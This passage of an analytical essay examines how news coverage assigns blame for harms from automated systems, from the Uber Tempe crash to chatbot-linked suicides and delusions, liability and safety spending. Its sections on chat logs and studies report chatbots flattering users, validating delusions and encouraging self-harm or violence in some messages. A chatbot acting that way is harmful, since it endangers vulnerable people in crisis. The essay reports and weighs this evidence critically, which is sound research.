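This is better evidence for thematic frames than most of the experiments on poverty or pensions, but the texts differed in more than form. Removing the dark clothing took away a fact that readers could hold against the victim, so the 30 per cent cannot be attributed to grammar alone. The thematic version also supplied a cause, bad lighting and fast traffic, and readers may have responded to that rather than to the statistics. If so, a report on a single crash could have much the same effect if it described the street well. Readers also had to divide blame among the parties, so one party's share may have fallen partly because another's rose, as in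 Joo's experiments with shares of blame.

None of the three versions mentioned the van's manufacturer, so the experiment did not address the question most relevant to chatbot coverage, which is whether describing a company's product decisions would shift blame to it. A fourth version could have tested this by adding, "The van's maker sells automatic braking for pedestrians as an optional extra, and this van did not have it."

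### A safety law without new habits in the newsroom

The history of cars counts against a strong version of the claim that episodic coverage, which treats each crash as an isolated event, lets companies escape accountability. Congress regulated car design in 1966 after a book, a scandal and a Senate subcommittee put pressure on the industry. Legislators acted without a prior change in local crash coverage, and half a century later reporters still covered most crashes as isolated events.

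Cars had been killing Americans in large numbers for more than forty years before the 1966 federal safety law, and different daily coverage might have brought it sooner. The early federal standards also mostly protected people inside cars. Pedestrians had no equivalent of Nader's book, and their deaths rose by 46 per cent between 2009 and 2016. Ralph and colleagues think local coverage helps to explain why that rise caused so little outcry. Larger vehicles, faster roads and drivers' phones could explain the rise itself, so a link between coverage and the deaths is plausible but not proven. Perhaps episodic reporting matters most for harms that no campaigner, court or committee has taken up.

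### The Tempe crash

The person at the wheel still took most of the legal blame when a car's software was doing the driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

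The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is more than enough distance to stop. But the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency, relied on Vasquez to do so, and deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

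The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak state oversight of testing as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board states that it does not assign fault or blame, so a reporter who turns "probable cause" into "to blame" adds a judgement that the investigators declined to make.

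In March 2019, eight months before the board's report, prosecutors announced that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

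### The moral crumple zone

The front of a modern car folds in a crash to absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this as a metaphor for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

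Elish traces the pattern in press coverage of several accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to "human error". The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But they needed to know the water level, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. Managers had also ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the pilots had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

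In Tempe, the first headlines were about a self-driving Uber that had killed a pedestrian. Then the police released video of Vasquez, the safety driver, looking down and gasping. Websites and television stations repeated it, and reporters began to treat her as the cause. The police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish bases this account on selected headlines rather than a count of articles, so the timing of the shift is an informed interpretation.

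Elish sees a related pattern in Google's tests of driverless cars. Between 2015 and 2017 Google published its accident records, and the press attributed nearly all the accidents to human drivers, although many were rear-end collisions that the test cars' unusual caution might have helped to cause. As in 1924, the accident data came from a company with an interest in who was blamed.

Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, which the New York Times attributed to a "computer mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could not have known of the malfunction, and that investigators had identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became public. A crumple zone is more likely when reporters cover an accident immediately and a visible person could have intervened.

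Vasquez only partly fits the concept, because she had real control over the car. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that nearly always works, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. The company knew it was testing an unfinished system and relied on a bored person as its main safeguard. Arizona's governor barred Uber's test cars from the state, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

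The chatbot user closest to Vasquez's position is the lawyer who files invented citations. Checking the output is part of a lawyer's job, but the tool is right often enough that some lawyers stop doing it. Adam Raine was a customer, and checking the output was not his job.

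## What evidence a story needs to assign blame accurately

The Tempe investigators knew when the car detected Elaine Herzberg, which brakes Uber had deactivated, and whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Reporters covering a chatbot death rarely know as much. Moving blame from a user to a developer makes a story more accurate only if the developer was at fault. To judge that, a reporter needs the chat record, what the developer knew at the time, which safeguards were in place and how they failed, and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot.

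### The chat record

The full chat history lets a reporter see who raised a subject first, how the chatbot responded and whether its responses changed over the months. The order matters because harm tends to build up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbot safety, describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A short excerpt might show an alarming reply without the fifty careful ones before it, or a helpline number without the months of flattery that came first.

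Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 of the messages. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in about 66 per cent of these cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Lawyers for either side could quote logs like these accurately to support opposite accounts.

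The chatbots did worse with the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 17 per cent of cases and encouraging it in 33 per cent. One passage of the paper gives the encouragement figure as 17 per cent, apparently by mistake.

Even a complete record contains only what the user typed, not what they told a friend or a doctor. Sincerity can also be hard to judge from text. Moore and colleagues revised their software many times to help it distinguish role-play from genuine statements.

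### What the developer knew and did

A reporter needs to establish when a developer knew about a risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of crisis, so the company cannot claim ignorance of the problem after that. But the estimates do not establish what it knew in April 2025, when Adam Raine died.

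The same publication has the best public evidence on safeguards. OpenAI tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and an updated version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

| Subject of the conversations | Earlier GPT-5: responses that met OpenAI's standard | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar crises | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
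| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

A rise from 27 to 92 per cent in about ten weeks suggests that the company was able to make the responses much better. Someone who had a manic episode in August was using the weaker version. However, OpenAI wrote both the tests and the standard, and the clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The scores also exaggerate how often the earlier model failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

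Critics sometimes treat a safety improvement as proof of fault. The comedian John Oliver told viewers that chatbot companies' changes seemed like "a tacit admission" that the products had not been ready for release. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* objects that this condemns companies for doing nothing and then for doing something. An improvement shows that a safer product was possible, but whether the company neglected to make one depends on when it found the problem and why it did not act sooner.

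A reporter also has to find out how a safeguard failed in each case. If Alan Pryce's app had no warning about stopping heart tablets, the developer is more to blame than if Pryce dismissed a clear one. If the app detected a dangerous question and answered it anyway, the developer had recognised the risk but failed to act on it.

### Crises that would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular person without the chatbot, but rates can show how often such crises would occur by chance.

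Suppose 50 million adults use a chatbot, in a country where 10 in every 100,000 adults die by suicide each year. If the chatbot has no effect and its users are typical, about 5,000 of them will die by suicide in a year. If 4 per cent of those 5,000 confide in the chatbot shortly before they die, 200 families a year could find a distressing conversation on a phone, although the chatbot caused none of the deaths. The table shows how that number changes if confiding in the chatbot affects the risk.

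| Effect on people who confide in the chatbot | Deaths among them in a year | Difference the chatbot made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | None |
| Raises their risk by a quarter | 250 | 50 more deaths |
| Lowers their risk by a quarter | 150 | 50 fewer deaths |

A reporter who knows of 36 such deaths cannot tell which row is true. Even if the chatbot raises the risk by a quarter, it accounts for only 50 of the 250 deaths, so a reporter who blamed it for one chosen at random would have a four in five chance of being wrong. The chat record can improve those odds. A chatbot that urged someone to hide their plans from their family is more likely to have made a difference than one that kept suggesting a doctor.

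If the chatbot lowers the risk, 150 families still have records of distressing conversations, while the 50 people it saved are unlikely to appear in any story. The developer could nevertheless be at fault for some of the 150 deaths, because a product that helps on balance may have a flaw its maker should have fixed.

Chatbot users are not typical of the general population, which makes it harder to compare the two groups. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 per cent of users turned to language models for mental health. If distressed people use chatbots more, heavy users will have more crises than other people even if chatbots do no harm. A fair comparison would be with equally distressed people who did not use a chatbot.

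The writer Andy Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, applied this reasoning to delusions. He estimated, very roughly, that 1 in 444 people is especially prone to religious delusions, which gives about 2.25 million vulnerable users among a billion weekly chatbot users. He then took a headline's figure of 10,000 people who believe that a chatbot is God and concluded that such a small number should not be surprising.

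Masley shows that coincidence could explain the reports, but his figures are also consistent with chatbots causing them. If chatbots gave delusions to one in 200 of the 2.25 million vulnerable users in his calculation, they would cause more than 11,000 cases, enough to account for all 10,000.

### What the current data show

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations that indicated suicidal planning. These groups overlap.

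OpenAI warns in a footnote that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter more when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users show signs of psychosis, and the system catches four in five of them but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It would then report a rate of 0.07 per cent, and more than two in five of the people it flagged would be false alarms. Moore and colleagues also found false alarms when they checked their own software's results by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as suicidal and only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent.

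OpenAI's rates are good evidence that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT. They cannot show whether ChatGPT left those people better or worse off, because OpenAI did not publish what happened to them or a comparable rate for people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI also expects to change its methods, so a later fall in the rates might not mean fewer crises.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through an online form. People who said they had been harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a death by suicide.

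The harms that people attribute to chatbots in these reports differ markedly from those in the news. Hudon and colleagues recorded an outcome for 61 articles, and in 35 of them it was death by suicide, compared with about 2 per cent of the 185 reports. Minors featured in 30 per cent of Hudon and colleagues' articles and 7 per cent of the reports. The median age in the reports was 35, and isolation, broken relationships and lost jobs were common, whereas a newspaper reader would probably picture a teenager who died.

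The reports cannot show whether chatbots caused the harms, and nobody verified them. They also cannot show how common such harms are, because people chose to submit them. The form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably helps explain why 55 per cent of first-hand reports mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis but only 9 per cent of second-hand reports did. Journalists who rely on family testimony may also miss earlier illness. The clinicians suspected that 45 per cent of people were having a first mental illness, which would matter a great deal for blame, but this was one of the judgements on which they agreed least.

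The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected show what the chatbots generated, which the 185 reports cannot. But the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so we can't infer anything about other users from the fact that all 19 showed such signs. Some of the logs also came through the Human Line Project, so the two samples may overlap. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest, which could mean that romance prolongs use or that people who talk longer become more romantic. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, nobody can tell which chatbot behaviors are dangerous.

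Hospital records can add an independent clinical view. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Raters identified 28 patients whose psychosis seemed connected with using AI. In 18 of these cases, the raters judged that the AI had mainly amplified a problem. Most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. But more than half of the search period came after that release, and the number of users was growing, so the timing is weak evidence that the model was to blame.

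The size of a study can also mislead readers. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) describes a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients which found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the researchers found mentions of chatbots in the notes of 126 patients. They judged that 38 of them had experienced possible harm, including 11 whose delusions worsened. Those 38 are about 7 in every 10,000 patients studied, though this is probably an undercount because doctors do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

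### Suicide and single causes

In their guidelines for reporting suicide, the World Health Organization and the British charity Samaritans advise against attributing a death to a single cause, describing the method in detail or using sensational headlines. They also recommend telling readers where to find help. One reason is that coverage can lead vulnerable people to imitate a suicide.

Coverage of chatbots often falls short of this advice. Of the 71 articles that Hudon and colleagues reviewed, only 4 raised alternative explanations and only 18 included crisis resources such as a helpline. The coders rated 29 headlines as alarmist. Reporters were more careful with verbs, using "alleged" in 33 of 61 articles and "caused" in only 5. But a reader who sees "alleged" learns that someone disputes the explanation without learning what else might explain the death.

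Headlines can imply a cause by giving a sequence of events and leaving readers to infer the connection. For example, Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports that a man "died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT", and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* also reports that the woman's mother is suing OpenAI.

The guidelines conflict with the demand for stories that hold developers accountable. A reporter who follows a complaint tends to repeat its single explanation. The strongest evidence against a developer may also be the most dangerous to publish, if it is an exchange about methods. In that case, a reporter can write that the chatbot answered a question about methods, without repeating the answer.

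The first problem is harder because both sides have an interest in how many causes a story includes. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks the public to reserve judgment because first court filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This is true, and it also helps OpenAI as a defendant. Techdirt complains that reporters concentrate on the chatbot and neglect the earlier warning signs and why nobody noticed them. That criticism is fair, but a death with several causes can still include a serious failure by a company, just as a defect in a car can worsen injuries in a crash it didn't cause.

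### The label "AI psychosis"

Reporters often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations. The phrase suggests a disease caused by AI, and Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues give this unproven causal claim as one reason for caution in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). They prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which means only that the two occurred together.

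They also give reasons to recognise the condition in some form. A name could prompt doctors to ask patients about chatbots, help researchers count cases and put pressure on developers. They think chatbots differ from earlier technologies because a user's beliefs shape the replies, and flattering replies strengthen those beliefs.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the label "AI psychosis" groups together unlike cases, from the worsening of an existing illness to falling in love with a chatbot. They note that people commonly apply it to the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, although the main allegations concern suicide and dependence. Cole's article about the man who died is tagged "ai psychosis", but its summary describes alleged emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

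A loose label also inflates counts. At Vanderbilt, 28 patients had psychosis connected with using AI, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. A reporter who searched the records for "AI" and "delusion" would have counted both groups.

The label "AI psychosis" doesn't help readers assign blame. "AI" suggests that the machine is the cause, and "psychosis" directs attention to the user's illness, but neither word refers to the company. A longer description, such as "he came to believe he was being watched, and the chatbot agreed with him for six weeks", avoids the diagnosis and tells readers what the chatbot did, which they can ask the developer about.

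### Foreseeable harm

Evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death does not by itself establish that its developer acted wrongly. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies are morally responsible when chatbots lead to "broadly foreseeable harms", even if the companies cannot fully control what a chatbot produces.

Voinea and colleagues treat conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and compare it with novels and video games. People linked Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides among young men, but Goethe could not rewrite copies that readers already owned or see who was reading them. Game developers can update a game after release. A chatbot company has less control over the content than a game developer because users help to create it. But the company sets the chatbot's initial personality,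 puts some topics off limits, changes the product after release and can monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues add that companies design chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality.

On this view, it was enough for OpenAI to foresee that some teenagers in crisis would confide in ChatGPT, without foreseeing Adam Raine's conversations in particular.

The strongest objection is that the principle would make companies responsible for nearly everything, because almost every kind of harm is foreseeable when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Masley argues that no company with a billion users could stop thousands of them from developing delusions, and he shares Altman's worry about restricting everyone else. Techdirt warns that the threat of liability might lead companies to block all discussion of suicide. If nobody could have prevented a harm without unacceptable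 tradeoffs, it is hard to call the failure to prevent it a fault.

The objection shows that foreseeing a harm is not enough to make a company blameworthy. It does not excuse a company that could reasonably have reduced the harm, and OpenAI's improved test scores suggest that some reductions were possible. Masley's comparison with Monster Energy, a drink that one woman developed religious delusions about, also leaves out the monitoring that Voinea and colleagues emphasise. The drink's maker does not hear from its customers during a crisis, whereas OpenAI's systems process every message and look for signs of one. Whether the company is to blame therefore depends on how much a particular safeguard would have cost, how many people it would have protected and how many useful conversations it would have ended.

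### Facts that make one case thematic

A reporter could turn the story of Alan Pryce into a thematic one, and make its blame more accurate, by finding out:

- how many people use the app, and how many similar cases hospitals have recorded over the same period;
- how often people of Pryce's age stop taking heart tablets without consulting a chatbot;
- what the company's tests had shown about medical questions, and when;
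- whether a warning appeared in Pryce's conversation, and how often it fails to appear in tests;
- how rival chatbots answer the same question;
- which agency, if any, could have required the company to test the app before release.

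## How blame affects what a developer spends on safety

Assigning blame accurately prevents harm only if the blame changes what someone does. The claim about news coverage assumes that developers who attract less blame come under less pressure, and that they then spend less on safety. Research on carmakers supports these assumptions less strongly than one might expect. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products soon after publicised deaths, but the lawsuits, news stories and political scrutiny arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The companies also announced new features without saying how much they spent on safety.

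### A model of safety spending

Suppose a chatbot would harm H people a year if its developer spent nothing on safety, and that spending x million dollars a year cuts the number to H·e^(−kx). Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how quickly spending works. When k is 0.1, each extra $1m prevents roughly a tenth of the harms that remain. Each harm that still happens costs the developer B million dollars. B is the chance that the developer has to pay, multiplied by the damages, plus the value of the reputation it loses. Its total yearly cost is:

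x + H·e^(−kx)·B

A developer that cares only about money chooses the x that makes this total smallest. An extra $1m of safety spending saves the developer about k·H·e^(−kx)·B million dollars, so it keeps spending until that saving falls to $1m. Solving for x gives ln(kHB)/k, where ln is the natural logarithm. If kHB is below 1, even the first million saves less than it costs, and the developer spends nothing.

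The table uses invented figures, with H at 200 and k at 0.1.

| Cost to the developer of each harm (B) | Best yearly spending | Harms left | Cost of each further harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | $13.9m | 50 | $0.09m |
| $1m | $30.0m | 10 | $0.40m |
| $2.5m | $39.1m | 4 | $1.5m |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the top row with no spending. Raising B from $0.2m to $1m prevents 40 more harms, but raising it again to $2.5m prevents only six more. Blame therefore does the most good when it falls on a company that has faced little of it. Whether preventing the last six is worth $1.5m each depends on the harm. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10m, so if the harms were deaths, even the spending in the bottom row would be too low. For an injury like that of Alan Pryce, the invented bus driver who spent six days in hospital,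 it would probably be too high.

With these figures, the developer spends nothing when B is below $50,000. Suppose damages average $5m but only one case in 500 leads to a payment, because families don't find the chats or can't find a lawyer. B is then $10,000, so the developer spends nothing and all 200 harms happen every year. If news stories prompt more families to look for the chats, and one case in 25 leads to a payment, B rises to $200,000 and the developer's best choice is to spend $13.9m and prevent 150 harms.

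A developer can also underspend because it misjudges H. If it believes its chatbot harms 50 people a year when the true number is 200, and B is $200,000, kHB appears to be exactly 1 and the developer spends nothing. This mistake would be easy to make with chatbots. According to an article in the South African publication Stuff, based on the review of 71 news articles, nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such harms occur.

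The model leaves out that many people would work on safety without the threat of a lawsuit and that some safeguards drive customers away, and nobody knows the value of k for a real chatbot. Its main use is to show that news coverage can affect spending only by changing what the developer expects a harm to cost, its beliefs about the harm, or how much its managers care.

### How blame becomes a cost

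Blame affects safety spending most directly through lawsuits. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) describes how a widely reported award against a carmaker may lead other injured people to contact a lawyer, make lawyers more willing to take similar cases, and change the terms on which the company can settle the cases it already faces.

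A social media case shows how much blame can cost a developer. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they built Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6m to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at six. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the trial was a test case for about 2,000 pending suits. The award is small for two companies worth trillions of dollars, but if a third of those suits ended the same way, the defendants would owe about $4bn. Both companies said they would appeal.

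Kaley's lawyers focused on infinite scroll, notifications and beauty filters, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies' lawyers pointed to records of abuse at home. The jurors had to decide only whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, not whether the apps had created them. That standard gives a company a financial reason to reduce harms that have several causes, including those a careful reporter could not blame on a single party.

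State governments can impose much larger costs. In August 2026, eight days after a suit by state attorneys general went to trial, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement with default time limits and night-time blocks for under-18s, age checks and an independent auditor. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the terms. *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19bn over ten years, rising to $17.1bn only if other platforms accept similar terms.

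Regulators and legislators can raise B for harms that no reporter has covered. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. An injured person can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A single $1,000 award is far below the $50,000 at which the hypothetical developer starts to spend on safety, so the law probably does more by requiring safeguards than by threatening damages.

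Customers can punish a company for its safety measures as well as for harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. Five months later, paying users objected when ChatGPT began to move sensitive conversations to a different model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* reports that one of them had mentioned a storm knocking over a plant, and ChatGPT told them to breathe and assured them they were safe. A company that loses subscribers because its safeguards irritate them has to count the lost subscriptions as part of x, its spending on safety.

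Staff and advisers can resign, or speak to reporters and lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix describe how the complaints eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 cite several whistleblowers. OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being were unanimously angry when the company went ahead with its plan for erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in a social-media post that Stuff reproduces. Such anger must hurt a company's recruitment and the trust people place in it, but there is no good estimate of how much, or of whether it changes a safety budget.

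A company's share price should reflect all these costs, to the extent that investors expect them. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by Claims Journal, put the "collective theoretical liability" of technology companies in school districts' suits over social media at almost $400bn. This estimate is not a forecast of what the companies will pay.

### Recalls and share prices

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, estimated that a recall reduced a carmaker's market value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost. They considered these losses large enough to deter companies from making hazardous cars. If they were right, investors would also punish a chatbot developer severely for each publicised failure, and regulators would have less to do.

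Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the finding in a paper of the same title and disputed it. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, looked at 91 major recalls between 1967 and 1983 that the Wall Street Journal had not signalled in advance. Share prices fell 0.64 per cent over the day before and the day of the announcement, then rose 1.11 per cent on the sixth and seventh days after it. Over the whole period, the change was close to zero.

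Neither the fall nor the rebound is solid evidence. The fall passes only a lenient statistical test, and it is hard to see why investors would take a week to change their minds. Bromiley and Marcus accept that the rebound may be an anomaly. Their breakdown by period is more useful because it shows a clear fall only in 1977 and 1978, when the federal safety agency was enforcing recalls vigorously, Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, and Ford was getting heavy publicity about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash. Publicity may have contributed to the fall, but so may enforcement and Chrysler's weakness.

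Bromiley and Marcus also asked what a manager would learn by watching the share price. The price rose after about 40 per cent of individual recalls, and the Wall Street Journal carried other news about the same company on 64 per cent of announcement days. A manager who remembered a few recalls could reasonably conclude that investors didn't care.

Their account of the Pinto is close to the model above. They compared a company's gains from selling 1.5 million defective cars with its losses, using estimates for the Pinto in 1981 dollars.

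| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the defect | $16.5m | $34.5m |
| Gained by selling the car earlier | $12.4m | $20.1m |
| Paid in legal costs and damages | $23.6m | $33.6m |
| Net gain without a recall | $5.3m | $21.0m |
| Cost of a recall | $33.8m | $150.8m |

By these estimates, lawsuits alone did not make the defect unprofitable, although the safety agency had linked it to 27 deaths. A recall could have done so. To deter the company, the probability of a recall had to be at least the gain divided by the cost of a recall. That threshold ranges from about 4 per cent, if the gain was small and the recall expensive, to 62 per cent, if the gain was large and the recall cheap. The range is too wide to settle whether Ford's managers made a rational bet, but it shows why enforcement matters more than bad publicity when a company expects to escape a recall.

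The table also includes the gain from an earlier release, which the simple model omits. Ford brought the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. The Raines accuse OpenAI of similarly rushing to release a model. For a chatbot developer racing its rivals, the main drawback of safety work may be delay, which a safety budget would not show.

Garber and Adams measured how widely newspapers reported verdicts against carmakers between 1985 and 1996, weighting each paper by its circulation. In the month after 61 such verdicts, sales of the model involved fell by 1 or 2 per cent on average, a tiny change compared with the normal variation in sales. Wider coverage did not clearly make the fall larger. After 64 verdicts against American manufacturers, their share prices did not typically fall.

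Only larger awards seemed to worry investors. For awards between roughly $25m and $75m, each extra $1m went with about $20m more in lost market value. The loss was also almost $400m larger when the Wall Street Journal reported the verdict, but that estimate rests on five cases and could easily be due to chance. The Journal's editors may also have chosen to cover the verdicts that mattered most to investors.

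These results don't prove that publicity is harmless to a company. A verdict usually comes years after the first reports of a defect, so buyers may already have reacted, and dealers may have cut prices to protect sales. Garber and Adams mention the Audi 5000, whose sales dropped after reports of sudden acceleration, including one on *60 Minutes* in 1986. They suspect writers choose such cases because the cases are extreme. Chatbot users may also behave differently from car buyers, since they can switch to a rival in a minute.

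A company can improve its products even when its share price barely moves. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is the best evidence here that a costly public failure changes a company's conduct, but it concerns recalls, which, unlike bad headlines, oblige a company to repair its product.

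### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

OpenAI and Character.AI announced most of their best-known safeguards within ten weeks of the Raines' lawsuit.

| Date | Company | Change | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | Described planned safeguards | The Raines sued that day |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | Set out plans for the next 120 days, including parental controls | The suit was a week old |
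| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Announced a system to predict users' ages | Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to senators that day |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Launched parental controls | A federal inquiry had opened that month |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Set up a council of eight experts on well-being | The federal inquiry continued |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | It faced several suits, and a Senate bill proposed a ban |

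eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* describes the plan of 2 September, which also included sending sensitive conversations to more advanced models. The next two steps appear in OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The inquiry was by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, report that OpenAI formed its council after the inquiry. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the company's decision to pressure from lawmakers and a raft of lawsuits.

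Legal pressure continued into 2026. About a week after the January settlements, Character.AI and the families' lawyers promised in a joint statement to work together on young people's safety, according to ABC 17 News. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it sued Character.AI on 8 January. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days that month.

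### Coverage or litigation

These dates are equally consistent with press coverage making companies act and with lawsuits doing so. Newspapers reported the Raines' lawsuit the day it was filed, and most of the articles that Hudon and colleagues reviewed mentioned a lawsuit. To separate the causes, a researcher would look for cases that had only one of the two.

In one modest example, OpenAI announced safety measures after reporters had written about users' delusions but before any family had sued it over a death. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, the company said it was working to detect signs of distress better and that ChatGPT would remind people to take breaks during long sessions. Press coverage, doctors' concerns or the company's own research could explain the change, which was smaller than those that followed the suit.

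Character.AI's history suggests that one well-publicised suit was not enough to make the company change its main product. Garcia sued in October 2024, and newspapers around the world covered the case. The company banned open-ended chats for under-18s a year later, after more families had sued, the trade commission had opened its inquiry and senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. The Senate bill had not become law, but if the company thought a ban was likely, it had less to lose by giving up those chats voluntarily than it would have had a year before.

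The Meta settlement is stronger evidence that litigation changes what a company does. Newspapers had covered the risks of Instagram for years, and the states had sued in 2023, but Meta accepted binding limits only once the trial had begun. Meta had introduced some protections for teenagers before the trial, and the terms oblige it to keep them. A company may add safeguards under pressure from the press, but a court order stops it from quietly withdrawing them.

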